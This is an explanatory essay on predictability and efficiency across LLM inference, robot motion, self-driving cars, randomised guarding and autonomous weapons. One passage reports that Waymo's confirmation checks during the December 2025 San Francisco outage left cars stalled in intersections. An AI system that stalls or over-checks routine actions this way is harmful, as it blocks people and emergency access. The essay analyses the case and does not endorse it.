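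Their alternative generates text in the ordinary way and checks only the requests that need to be repeatable. After a few dozen tokens, the system recalculates them in a batch of fixed size. If they all match, it releases them to the user. Otherwise, it replaces the first mismatched token with the recalculated one, discards everything after it and continues from there. Checking is faster than generating because the system can recalculate many tokens at once but has to generate them one at a time. When one request in 11 had to be repeatable, the system generated 911 tokens per second, about 2% below the ordinary speed. When every request had to be repeatable, it redid at most 11% of the tokens. These results come from one fairly small model, but they suggest that repeatability can have little effect on speed when few requests need it.

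### What repeatable answers are good for

Repeatability makes debugging easier and tests more trustworthy. Some faults appear only when particular requests share a batch, and engineers struggle to fix faults they can't reproduce. Qi and colleagues gave a model 188 tasks that involved calling other software, and found that two of the calls changed when the shape of the batch changed. That is only about 1%, but a software agent that makes hundreds of calls could easily take a different action because of other users' requests.

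An auditor can also rerun a recorded prompt to check that a company's model produced a particular answer, but Zhao and colleagues guarantee the same answer only if the rerun uses the same type of hardware and the same software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can noticeably change a model's answers, especially in models that reason at length before answering. A company that wants auditors to be able to check its records later may therefore have to keep old hardware and software working.

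Repeatable calculations can also help with training. In reinforcement learning, a language model often generates answers with one program and learns from them with another. The two programs round differently, so the model learns from answers that don't quite match its current behaviour. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, training collapsed partway through when the researchers ignored this mismatch. It went smoothly when they made the two programs' results identical, and also when they kept the mismatch but applied a standard statistical correction.

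Gond and colleagues point out that many users don't need repeatable answers, and that variety is often useful in creative work. Repeatability can also hide uncertainty. Different answers to the same question give the user a clue that the model was close to choosing something else each time. If the system always repeats the same answer, users can't judge the model's confidence from agreement between runs.

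Repeatability also doesn't help much with a prompt that nobody has tried. Someone who has seen a repeatable model's answer to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" knows that the same prompt will produce the same answer every time, but can't work out from it what "Who was Richard Feynman?" will produce. A company whose system only uses a few hundred fixed prompts could run them all in advance and read the answers. Most users write their own prompts, so they can't know the output until the model produces it.

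## Robots and cars that share space with people

A processor that idles so that the brakes always respond on time loses only some of its own output. A robot that works beside people also affects how fast they work, so any estimate of the efficiency lost to predictability has to include their time, such as the time nurses spend waiting for the hospital's robot.

### Motion that people expect and motion that shows the goal

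Predictable motion is what people expect from a robot whose goal they know, and legible motion reveals the goal to people who don't know it. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives a formula for each.

For predictable motion, they assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently. If C(path) is the cost of a path by the observer's idea of efficiency, such as its length, then

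predictability(path) = e^(−C(path)).

The path that the observer considers most efficient gets the highest predictability score. If the observer and the engineer agree on what makes a path efficient, choosing the most predictable path sacrifices no efficiency.

For legible motion, the model assumes that someone watching a robot arm compares the possible goals by how much closer the arm has come to each:

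P(G | path so far) ∝ e^(V(start, G) − V(now, G)) × P(G)

Here V(start, G) is the cost of the cheapest path from the starting point to goal G, V(now, G) is the cost of the cheapest path from the arm's present position, and P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was before the arm moved. The symbol ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the whole movement:

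legibility(path) = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is largest at the start, when knowing the goal is most useful. It could be the time remaining, for example.

Suppose a robot is about to pick up one of two cups. They stand 40 cm in front of its hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. Every 5 cm of movement has a cost of 1, and the observer at first thinks the robot is equally likely to reach for either cup. The table compares three ways of reaching the right-hand cup. In each, the hand moves in two straight lines, first to a point 10 cm forward and then to the cup.

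| Position after moving 10 cm forward | Observer's probability for the right-hand cup | Length of the whole path |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 cm to the right (the direct path) | 58% | 41 cm |
| 10 cm to the right | 77% | 44 cm |
| 30 cm to the right | 94% | 68 cm |

The second path makes the goal much clearer but is 7% longer. In this model, then, legibility requires extra movement, but predictability does not.

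The calculated probability keeps rising as the hand swings further out, so a program that maximises legibility alone may keep exaggerating the motion forever. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that this can happen in a simple case with two goals. But in their tests, when the robot's path became very inefficient, more people believed that it wasn't going for either object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap C(path). Designers can find the cap by testing when further exaggeration stops helping people recognise the goal.

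### When people don't expect the cheapest path

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the formulas on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a person. Each video showed a direct or exaggerated reach for one of two objects. Some participants drew the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and scored more for an early correct answer. On this second test, participants averaged 6.75 for exaggerated reaches and 5.73 for direct ones, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5.

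The direct path matched people's expectations better for the dot and, according to the paper, for the person, but not for HERB. The researchers then asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and got five different answers. One expected it to come in from the side because its large hand might otherwise knock over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time.

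A robot can be predictable without losing efficiency only if people expect it to take its most efficient path. People expected HERB to take various other paths, and a robot can't match all of them. The designer would have to choose a path that many people expect, even if it's longer, or let people watch the robot until they learn how it moves.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) proposes, but does not test, a way to replace the assumed cost function with evidence from people. People would demonstrate how they think the robot should move, and the method would score the robot's path by its probability under a statistical model of those demonstrations. People's corrections while the robot works would refine the model. This would deal with an unusual body like HERB's, provided that the people who give demonstrations resemble those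 who will later stand next to the robot.

### A robot and a person making tea

Videos can show whether people recognise a goal sooner, but not whether they get more work done. In a 2015 experiment, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people prepare tea orders with HERB. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and collect ingredients from bins of the same colour. Everyone worked with three motion planners, in varying order:

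- a functional planner, which tries random arm positions until it finds a route to the cup without collisions,
- a predictable planner, which takes the efficient route, and
- a legible planner, which exaggerates the movement to show which cup the robot is reaching for.

The main test was the third order, where the cups were close together. The researchers measured coordination time, from the start of the robot's movement until the participant named the right colour or reached for the right ingredients. It was a third shorter with legible than with predictable motion, and longest with functional motion. Of the 18 participants, 17 recognised the cup sooner with legible than with predictable motion. On the first order, where the cups were further apart, there was no difference between the two.

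Total task time, measured until the last ingredient reached the tray, was significantly shorter with predictable motion than with functional motion. Legible motion was faster than predictable motion for 15 of the 18 participants, but the average difference was small enough to be due to chance. The video recordings suggest that the difference was small because some participants recognised the cup early, then lost part of the time they had gained when they looked back at the robot to check.

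Participants reported significantly less trust in the robot with functional motion than with legible or predictable motion. Trust ratings for legible and predictable motion did not differ significantly, although 12 of the 18 participants preferred the legible robot overall.

The experiment probably overstates how bad functional motion usually is. Its planner gives a different route each time, so the researchers generated several for each reach and used the least legible one. They wanted to include cases where the arm happens to mislead people, and one participant did say that the robot had "tricked" them. An average route from the same planner would presumably have caused less delay.

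It also leaves out most of the efficiency lost by moving legibly. All three movements took the same time, so the arm covered the longer legible path by moving faster. A robot already at its speed limit would need extra time. Suppose that a direct reach takes 4 seconds and the person recognises the cup after 3. A path that is 7% longer takes the robot about 0.3 seconds more, while recognising the cup a third sooner saves the person 1 second. Whether the order is ready earlier depends on who finishes last. In the experiment, the robot took longer to do its part than the participants did, so the time they saved may not have made the tea ready any sooner.

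Participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the direct path, which was designed to be predictable. Some even called the direct path inefficient. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people were treating whichever motion helped them as the one they had expected, so they showed videos to 16 other people who didn't have to guess the goal. About 70% of this group's choices favoured the direct path. An engineer who asks users whether a robot is predictable may therefore be measuring how easy it is to work with.

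Legibility seems to help less when people don't have to act early. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm that placed coloured shapes in holes, and to push it towards the right hole when they thought it was about to fail. Legible motion did not significantly improve their judgement of when the robot needed correcting. With only 10 people per condition, the study could have missed a modest benefit. But participants who saw predictable or legible motion waited, on average, until the arm had completed at least 84% of its path before correcting it. By that point even a direct path shows where the arm is going, so earlier clues would have helped little.

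### Exaggerating only when the goal is unclear

A robot can save movement by exaggerating its path only when objects are close together, since a direct path is clear enough when they are far apart. Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) built a controller that does this in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*. They trained a general model on 200 demonstrations of reaching, from nearly straight paths to strongly curved ones. They then trained two small add-ons, one on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and one on the most efficient fifth. Before moving, the robot checks whether another object lies inside an ellipse around its route to the target. If one does, the robot uses the legible add-on, and otherwise it uses the efficient one.

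The table gives the results for a simulated arm reaching for one of two blocks. "Separation", a proxy for legibility, measures how far the arm stays from the wrong block, especially early on. The researchers scaled both scores to the range found in the demonstrations, so a score of 0.43 doesn't mean the path is 57% longer.

| Controller | Separation, blocks close | Efficiency, blocks close | Separation, blocks apart | Efficiency, blocks apart |
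|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Always legible | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Switches between styles | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

The switching controller loses some efficiency when the blocks are close together, though much less than the controller that always exaggerates. When the blocks are farther apart, it is more efficient than the general model because its add-on learned only from the best demonstrations. All the controllers reached the target more than 98% of the time.

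These scores don't show that people work faster with the switching robot. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues ran the controller on a real arm but left tests with human observers for later. The robot needed about 5 seconds on average to compute a movement, as it did with the general model, so computing time could matter more to a person waiting beside it than a few extra centimetres of path. Switching also gives people two styles to learn, and the first exaggerated reach might surprise someone who has seen only direct ones.

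### Planning around what others expect

With a robot arm, one person watches and one machine moves. On a road, every driver is trying to predict the others, and each prediction changes what the driver does. In 2025, Chiva Gil, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination*, tried to make vehicles easier to predict in this situation. Robots and self-driving cars commonly use a prediction model to forecast where the vehicles around them will go. In this method, a car also runs the model on itself, to estimate what the others expect it to do, then adds a penalty for departing from that forecast. It chooses the plan that minimises

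Σ (Jₖ + γᵏ × λ × Dₖ)

where Jₖ is the ordinary cost of step k of the plan, such as slow progress, and λ sets the weight on predictability. The factor γ is less than 1, so later steps, which the others will have time to predict again, count for less. Dₖ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the planned position is from the predicted one. If both are bell curves of the same width, then

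D = (distance between their centres)² / (2 × width²).

If other drivers expect a car to be in a certain place, give or take half a metre, a plan that puts it 1 metre away has a divergence of 2. If they can only predict its position to within a metre, the same plan has a divergence of 0.5. The same deviation is therefore penalised more when other drivers are more confident about what the car will do. An entropy penalty can favour a car that races through a roundabout, because it doesn't account for what other drivers expect.

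In simulations of a T-junction and a lane merge, cars without the penalty often got stuck. Each car hesitated, the model treated the hesitation as giving way, and the resulting forecasts made both cars hesitate longer. The researchers ran each scene 30 times at each penalty weight.

| Scene | Weight λ | Runs that ended in deadlock | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction | 0 | 30% | 30.2 m |
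| | 2.5 | 0% | 51.2 m |
| | 5 | 0% | 47.0 m |
| Lane merge | 0 | 73% | 46.9 m |
| | 2.5 | 0% | 75.8 m |
| | 5 | 0% | 69.9 m |

A moderate penalty increased the distance travelled by 70% at the junction and 62% at the merge. Doubling the penalty reduced the distance by about 8% in both scenes. Some predictability sped up traffic by settling which car went first, but more of it slowed the cars without preventing any further deadlocks. The cars benefited because they all used the same prediction model. Chiva Gil and colleagues think a warehouse could use one model across its own fleet, and that car manufacturers could agree on one as an industry standard.

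They also tested a single car among recorded human drivers, using scenes that the robotaxi company Waymo had published. The recorded cars followed their original paths whatever the test car did. The table compares the results without a penalty to those with the smaller of the two penalty weights tested.

| Scene | Collisions, no penalty | Collisions, with penalty | Distance, no penalty | Distance, with penalty |
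|---|---|---|---|---|
| First crossing | 43% | 0% | 74.5 m | 68.4 m |
| Second crossing | 87% | 0% | 75.8 m | 55.4 m |
| Intersection | 27% | 0% | 69.7 m | 72.7 m |
| Emergency | 53% | 0% | 61.4 m | 68.9 m |

The penalty reduced the distance travelled by 8% at the first crossing and 27% at the second, and increased it in the other two scenes. The collision rates without the penalty are far higher than on real roads, partly because a recorded driver can't brake or swerve. For the same reason, the improvement can't have come from other drivers finding the car easier to predict. Chiva Gil and colleagues suggest that driving more like a person kept the car in situations where its own prediction model worked. The model was trained on human driving, so when the car drove in ways that people don't, the model made worse predictions, such as that another car would give way when it didn't.

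A car can also follow expectations too closely. With the larger weight, collisions at the second crossing rose again to 23%. In another test, a robot had to reach goal B, but an observer thought there was a 70% chance it was heading for goal A. With a very high weight on predictability, the robot moved as the observer expected. This made the observer more confident that it was heading for A, and the robot never reached B.

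### The gap between two cars

Matching other drivers' expectations makes collisions less likely, but it doesn't rule any out. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets constraints that a car must always satisfy. The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident and can make up for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. The car could still be in an accident, since a car boxed in by others can't stop them from hitting it.

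"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues that test driving alone cannot establish that a self-driving car is safe. In the United States, human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and the test would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. With exact constraints, an engineer can check the planning rules directly, although the car's sensors still need testing.

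The best-known constraint is the minimum distance behind another car:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The formula covers the case where the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at B. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may be accelerating at a, and then brakes at b or harder. The first two terms give the distance it covers before braking, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the distance the front car needs to stop. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. In Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, the car behind brakes as soon as the gap falls below the minimum, and continues until it has restored the gap or stopped.

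Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a possible acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of at least 4 m/s² behind and at most 8 m/s² in front. Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

If every car is 5 metres long and keeps this gap, a lane carries about 1,590 cars an hour. That is almost the same as with careful human drivers, who follow the two-second rule, leave 40 metres and fit 1,600 cars an hour into a lane. It is 45% less than the 2,880 cars an hour possible with a one-second gap, or 20 metres, but that gap is 20 metres too short for the worst case.

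The loss also depends on how busy the road is and how many cars follow the rule. At 1,000 cars an hour, the lane can carry all the traffic with either gap. On a full road, capacity falls by only about 8% if one car in ten keeps the 40-metre gap and the rest keep 20 metres. It falls by the full 45% only if every car keeps the 40-metre gap.

Most of the gap in the example comes from uncertainty about braking. The formula must allow for the front car braking twice as hard as the car behind. If the car behind were guaranteed to brake harder, the gap would shrink quickly.

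| Braking that the car behind guarantees | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 2,670 |
| 8 m/s² | 12.8 m | 4,040 |

With the strongest guarantee, the lane carries more cars than it would with one-second gaps, and no car can hit the one in front if the assumptions hold. Better knowledge of what a car can do helps here in the same way that a tighter bound on a task's running time helps in a brake controller. But the guarantee has to hold on a wet road with worn tyres, and hard braking is unpleasant for passengers.

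Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want companies to settle these numbers with regulators. They also require the rules to allow agile driving, because they expect an overly defensive car to confuse human drivers and block traffic.

### When a whole fleet stops to ask

Waymo's cars blocked traffic in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, after a power failure put out traffic lights across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Some of Waymo's cars stopped at dark signals and didn't cross. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and it suspended the service that evening.

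Waymo explained what had happened a few days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes first send a request for someone to confirm that this is the safest choice. With so many signals out at once, the requests arrived faster than the company could answer them, and some cars waited in already congested streets. Waymo had introduced the check early on "out of an abundance of caution", and says it worked in smaller outages.

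A hypothetical fleet shows how such a rule can fail suddenly. Suppose staff can answer 600 requests an hour, and each moving car sends two an hour during an outage. A fleet of 250 cars sends 500 requests an hour, and hardly any car has to wait. A fleet of 500 would send 1,000, so the backlog grows until enough cars have stopped to cut new requests to 600 an hour. At that point 300 cars are moving, only 50 more than with the smaller fleet, and 200 are stopped in the road, waiting about 20 minutes each.

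For a single car at a dark traffic signal, waiting a few seconds for confirmation is a precaution that causes little delay. Problems arise when hundreds of cars need help for the same reason at the same moment, which testing one car at a time wouldn't reveal. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing them could mean moving particular cars first, which is hard for a company whose system treats each car as independent.

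The confirmation check also made the cars harder to predict. Drivers know what to expect at a four-way stop, where cars take turns, but they couldn't tell whether a stationary Waymo car was giving way, waiting for an answer, or broken, or how long it would stay there. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that a robot's fallback behaviour be simple and recognisable, and warn that people can't work with robots that halt too often. A rule to stop and ask when unsure is simple to state, but a driver behind the car can't recognise it, because they see only that the car isn't moving.

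Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that Saturday. It doesn't say how many cars stalled, or for how long, so we can't tell from that figure how often the rule failed. It also doesn't mention the mobile phone network, which Axios reports also failed. Axios attributes the danger to cars losing contact with the people who assist them remotely, and warns that hundreds of stationary cars could block emergency vehicles after an earthquake or a fire. Hiring more staff would shorten a backlog but wouldn't help a car that can't reach them.

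In the same December post, Waymo announced that it was giving all its cars information about regional power failures so they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should help with both problems, since cars that send fewer requests depend less on staff and on the network. Waymo also promised to revise its emergency procedures, coordinate further with the mayor's team, and update its training for first responders.

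With fewer checks, more of the car's own mistakes will go uncorrected. Waymo didn't publish in the post how often its staff had overruled a car at a dark signal, so outsiders can't judge whether the change makes the streets safer. If staff almost never did, the check was mostly causing delay. If they often did, it would be safer to keep the check and limit how many cars can stop in traffic at once, for instance by sending some of the fleet to park as soon as the backlog starts to grow. During the outage, Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves, after city officials had urged residents to stay off the streets.

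## Opponents who exploit a predictable machine

Most people who share a corridor or a road with a machine want it to do its job, or at least to stay out of their way, but a few want it to fail. Predictability can help those few, because if they can foresee what the machine will do, they can plan around it. A predictable machine can therefore fail where a less predictable one would have succeeded.

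Predicting a machine's behavior helps an opponent only if that behavior leaves an opening. Anyone can predict that a good lock will stay shut when someone tries the wrong key, but knowing this doesn't help them open it. Similarly, a thief may know that the hospital's robot comes down the middle corridor at noon, but still can't get at the medicines if they travel in a steel box that only the ward can open.

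A thief may not need to predict a hospital delivery robot's route. If every trip starts at the pharmacy door, the thief can wait there, and choosing the corridor at random would not protect the delivery. The hospital also has to consider how often thefts happen. If it loses one delivery a decade, random routes would inconvenience the nurses every day and prevent very little theft.

The argument is much stronger when attackers are common, can choose among several targets, and can watch the machine before they choose.

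### One guard and two gates

Suppose a robot protects two gates but can guard only one of them each day. An attack on the guarded gate fails. A successful attack does 3 units of damage at the first gate and 1 at the second. The attacker has watched for months, knows how often the robot guards each gate, and picks the gate with the higher expected damage.

If the guard always stands at the first gate, the attacker goes to the second and the owner loses 1. Now suppose that the guard picks its post at random each morning and stands at the first gate with probability p. The expected damage is 3(1 − p) from an attack on the first gate and p from an attack on the second. Raising p protects the first gate and exposes the second, so the attacker's best option is worth least when the two are equal:

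3(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 0.75.

The owner then loses 0.75 on average, whichever gate the attacker chooses.

| Days at the first gate | Expected loss, attack on first gate | Expected loss, attack on second gate | Loss to an attacker who knows the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | **0.75** |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0% | 3 | 0 | 3 |

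The owner doesn't have to hide this policy. He could announce on a sign that the guard stands at the first gate three days in four, and this wouldn't help an attacker who didn't know the guard's post that day. A policy can therefore be open to public inspection and debate while each action stays unpredictable.

More randomness isn't always better. A guard that tosses a fair coin is harder to predict than one that favours the first gate, but it loses 1.5, which is worse than never moving. The timing has to be random too. A guard that repeats a cycle of three days at the first gate and one at the second has the right proportions, but an attacker who notices the cycle strikes on the fourth day and does damage worth 3.

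Randomising helps only if enough attackers know the guard's routine. Someone who hasn't watched the guard will probably head for the more valuable gate. A guard that always stands there stops every such attack, while the randomising guard misses one in four and loses 0.75 on average. If a fraction q of attackers know the routine, the fixed guard loses an average of q per attack, while the randomising guard still loses 0.75. The fixed guard is therefore better unless more than three quarters of attackers know the routine. A warehouse that mostly attracts opportunists may not need a random patrol.

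Some people have a good reason to know where the guard is, such as the technician who repairs it. The owner can draw the posts for the whole month in advance and give the technician the list. The guard is then fully predictable to one person and unpredictable to everyone else, which is possible because predictability is relative to an observer. But the list can leak. An attacker who knows today's post always goes to the other gate, and on a typical day does expected damage of

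0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5.

That loss is twice what the owner loses when the list stays secret, and more than the owner ever loses with a fixed guard. If attackers learn where the guard is posted that day more than a third of the time, the owner would do better to leave the guard at the first gate.

Random actions are also harder to audit. An inspector who finds the guard at the second gate one morning can't tell whether it is following the policy or has broken down. Counting days gives only a rough check, because a guard that follows the policy will usually spend between about 66 and 84 days out of 100 at the first gate. The owner can deal with this by keeping the list for the inspector to check afterwards.

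### Pedestrians and cars that always yield

The opponents of a self-driving car are mostly people who want it to get out of their way. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) studies encounters between these cars and pedestrians using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its model is based on the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

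In Millard-Ball's model, a pedestrian gave way to an ordinary car but crossed in front of a self-driving one, which stopped, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*. He explains in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) that pedestrians today usually yield even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose from a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. They know that a self-driving car has neither problem and will obey the law.

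An example with invented numbers shows how sharply pedestrians' behaviour could change. Suppose that crossing now instead of waiting is worth 10 cents to a pedestrian, and that being hit would be as bad as losing $1 million. Crossing is then worthwhile only if the chance of a collision is below one in 10 million. If human drivers fail to stop for one pedestrian in 100,000, stepping out has an expected cost of $10, so the pedestrian waits. If a self-driving car fails only once in 100 million times, the expected cost is 1 cent, so the pedestrian crosses and the car loses time by stopping.

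If a self-driving car's 20-block trip normally takes 5 minutes, and pedestrians force a 10-second stop on half the blocks, the trip takes a third longer. Millard-Ball expects cyclists to ride in the middle of the lane because they can count on self-driving cars to brake, and thinks the cars might cut in front of one another for the same reason.

Huseyin (2016), in *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets says study*, reports that pedestrians and cyclists could exploit the cars' "predictable and safe behaviour". They can do this because the cars predictably give way. Predictability alone wouldn't give pedestrians an advantage. Millard-Ball points out that a good way to win at chicken is to be someone who won't swerve under any circumstances. A train is at least as predictable as a self-driving car, but hardly anyone steps in front of one to save a few seconds, because it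 won't give way.

The model also assumes that the car has room to stop. With a response time of half a second and braking of 6 m/s², a car needs about 10 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 23 metres from 50 km/h. A pedestrian who steps out within the stopping distance risks being hit even if the car follows every traffic law, so exploitation should be most common on slow city streets.

Pedestrians also have to know which cars drive themselves. As The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes, Millard-Ball expects self-driving cars to arrive gradually, and people who can't tell them from other cars may wait to be sure that a car has seen them. In the example above, a pedestrian who couldn't tell the difference would keep waiting until more than 99% of cars were self-driving. Anyone close enough to see an empty driver's seat no longer has that reason to wait.

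A model can't establish whether people actually behave this way. Millard-Ball told his university that he wanted to step in front of a self-driving car himself but always noticed them too late. Many people may wait out of habit or politeness, or because they trust the car less than people in the model do. A fair test would compare how often people step out in front of self-driving cars and ordinary ones on the same streets. Traffic jams alone wouldn't show exploitation, since self-driving cars can block a street for other reasons, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power failure.

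#### Ways to stop pedestrians exploiting the cars

A city could keep traffic moving through enforcement. Millard-Ball lists removing crosswalks, fencing off the road from the pavement, and penalising jaywalkers more often. These measures would work without changing the cars, but they make walking harder for everyone, including people who would have waited anyway.

A city could also choose to give pedestrians priority, turning busy streets over to them and having cars drop passengers at the edge of the district. In the article by Huseyin, Millard-Ball suggests "shared-space" streets, which are deliberately ambiguous about who goes where. On such a street, a car that always yields does what the planners want, even though the journey is slower, because they intend it to be.

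Drivers may respond by not switching to self-driving cars. Boing Boing's *Game theory* (2017) describes a scenario in which people decide that checking email on the way to work isn't worth the longer trip, and keep driving themselves to retain their advantage over pedestrians. Human drivers would then remain on the streets, even though self-driving cars were supposed to replace them.

Making the car itself more assertive is harder than randomising a guard's post because, unlike a guard's absence from a gate, a car that occasionally doesn't stop hurts innocent people. To deter the pedestrian in the example, the car would have to hit more than one in every 10 million people who stepped out, and no manufacturer could defend doing that on purpose.

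A car can still be assertive without threatening anyone. It could keep its normal speed while a pedestrian is standing on the kerb, as long as it could still stop in time, and move off promptly when a pedestrian waves it on. This would reduce exploitation by defeating people who only pretend to step out, but the car would still have to stop for anyone who really did.

### Weapons that a commander can foresee but an enemy can't

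Opponents on a battlefield have strong reasons to study how a machine behaves. A commander needs to be able to predict what a weapon will do without the enemy being able to predict it too.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated it. Its sensors look for a "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, called on states to adopt binding rules for these weapons. It asked them to

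- prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose design or use leaves people unable to understand, predict and explain their effects well enough,
- prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and
- limit the targets, duration, area and situations of use of all others, with effective human supervision.

The defence analyst Paul Scharre told Defense One (2021) that this position was nuanced and that many states were likely to be guided by it.

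In a paper for the United Nations, the ICRC (2019) called the consequences of using autonomous weapons unpredictable because the user doesn't choose the specific target, or the precise time and place of the strike. In that sense every autonomous weapon is unpredictable, including a landmine. The proposed ban is narrower. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes it as covering weapons whose operator cannot predict the outcome of using force, because of how the weapon is designed or used.

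#### The legal case for a ban

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC argues that existing law rules out many unpredictable weapons. Customary law bans any weapon that can't be aimed at a specific military target, or whose effects can't be limited as the law requires. The ICRC says that using a weapon is "tantamount to blind firing" if its users can't understand, predict or explain what it will do. It is especially concerned about weapons that keep learning after activation, since they may start to apply force in ways their users didn't foresee.

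The ICRC also argues from the commander's duties. The law requires people, not machines, to judge whether an attack is lawful. A commander can't make that judgement at the moment of the strike, because the weapon determines the timing. The ICRC concludes that the commander has to make it when activating the weapon, for every strike it might carry out, across the whole area and for as long as it is active.

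This is a demand for a guarantee about the worst case, like the bound on a brake controller's running time, and it is easier to meet if the weapon can do less. Suppose a weapon searches 10 square kilometres for one hour, and the chance that a civilian vehicle matching the target profile drives through any given square kilometre in an hour is one in 10,000. The chance that at least one such vehicle enters the search area is about one in 1,000. If the weapon searches 100 square kilometres for 24 hours, the chance rises to about one in five.

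The type of target matters too. An enemy warship will still be a military target an hour after a commander activates the weapon, but by then a lorry may have stopped carrying ammunition, and a soldier may have surrendered. The ICRC therefore thinks it difficult, if not impossible, to use autonomous weapons lawfully against people, or against objects that are military targets only because of their current use.

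Swarms of weapons that coordinate with one another may behave in ways that users can describe only with probabilities. The ICRC doubts that a commander could anticipate the effects of such a weapon well enough to direct it or limit those effects. The owner of the guard robot also knows only the odds of where it will stand, but that uncertainty is tolerable because the owner has accepted both possible posts in advance. A commander may be unable to list everything a swarm could do, let alone show that all of it is lawful.

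#### Military objections

The most direct military objection is that limits which make a weapon predictable to its commander may also make it predictable to the enemy. An enemy who learns the target profile can disguise vehicles or build decoys, and one who learns that the weapon switches off after an hour can hide until it does. The ICRC names hacking, spoofing and deceptive countermeasures among the dangers that make autonomous weapons less reliable in war than similar machines are in peacetime. These dangers also weaken an argument in its 2019 paper, which pointed out that standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars already set strict requirements for predictability, because those machines rarely have to work while an army tries to deceive them.

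Secrecy partly addresses the risk that opponents will exploit a predictable weapon. A commander can know the target profile, search area and shut-off time without publishing them. The weapon can also vary its route at random, provided that every possible route and strike is lawful. However, a stolen plan could make the weapon easier to exploit.

Limits in a treaty can't be secret. If a treaty restricted autonomous weapons to objects that are always military, such as radars and warships, an enemy would know that supplies in ordinary lorries were safe from these weapons. This would be a real loss for an army that obeyed the rule, but it could still attack the lorries with weapons that a person aims. Civilians would also know that no autonomous weapon could lawfully target their lorries.

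Armies already accept many of these limits. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. Almost all the weapons have a human supervisor who can intervene. The objection is therefore stronger against limits on future weapons, as armies add AI, develop swarms and widen the range of targets. With those limits, governments would give up possible advantages before knowing how large they are.

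### Where the UN talks stand

States discuss lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The 2025 *Rolling text* from the convention's group of governmental experts (GGE on LAWS) describes such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Predictability has had an uncertain place in the drafts. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* says that before the group's March 2026 session, some participants complained that the draft left out language on predictability, traceability and reliability that the group had previously agreed.

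The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The report contains elements of a possible agreement but doesn't specify whether that agreement should be legally binding. Turkey said it was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

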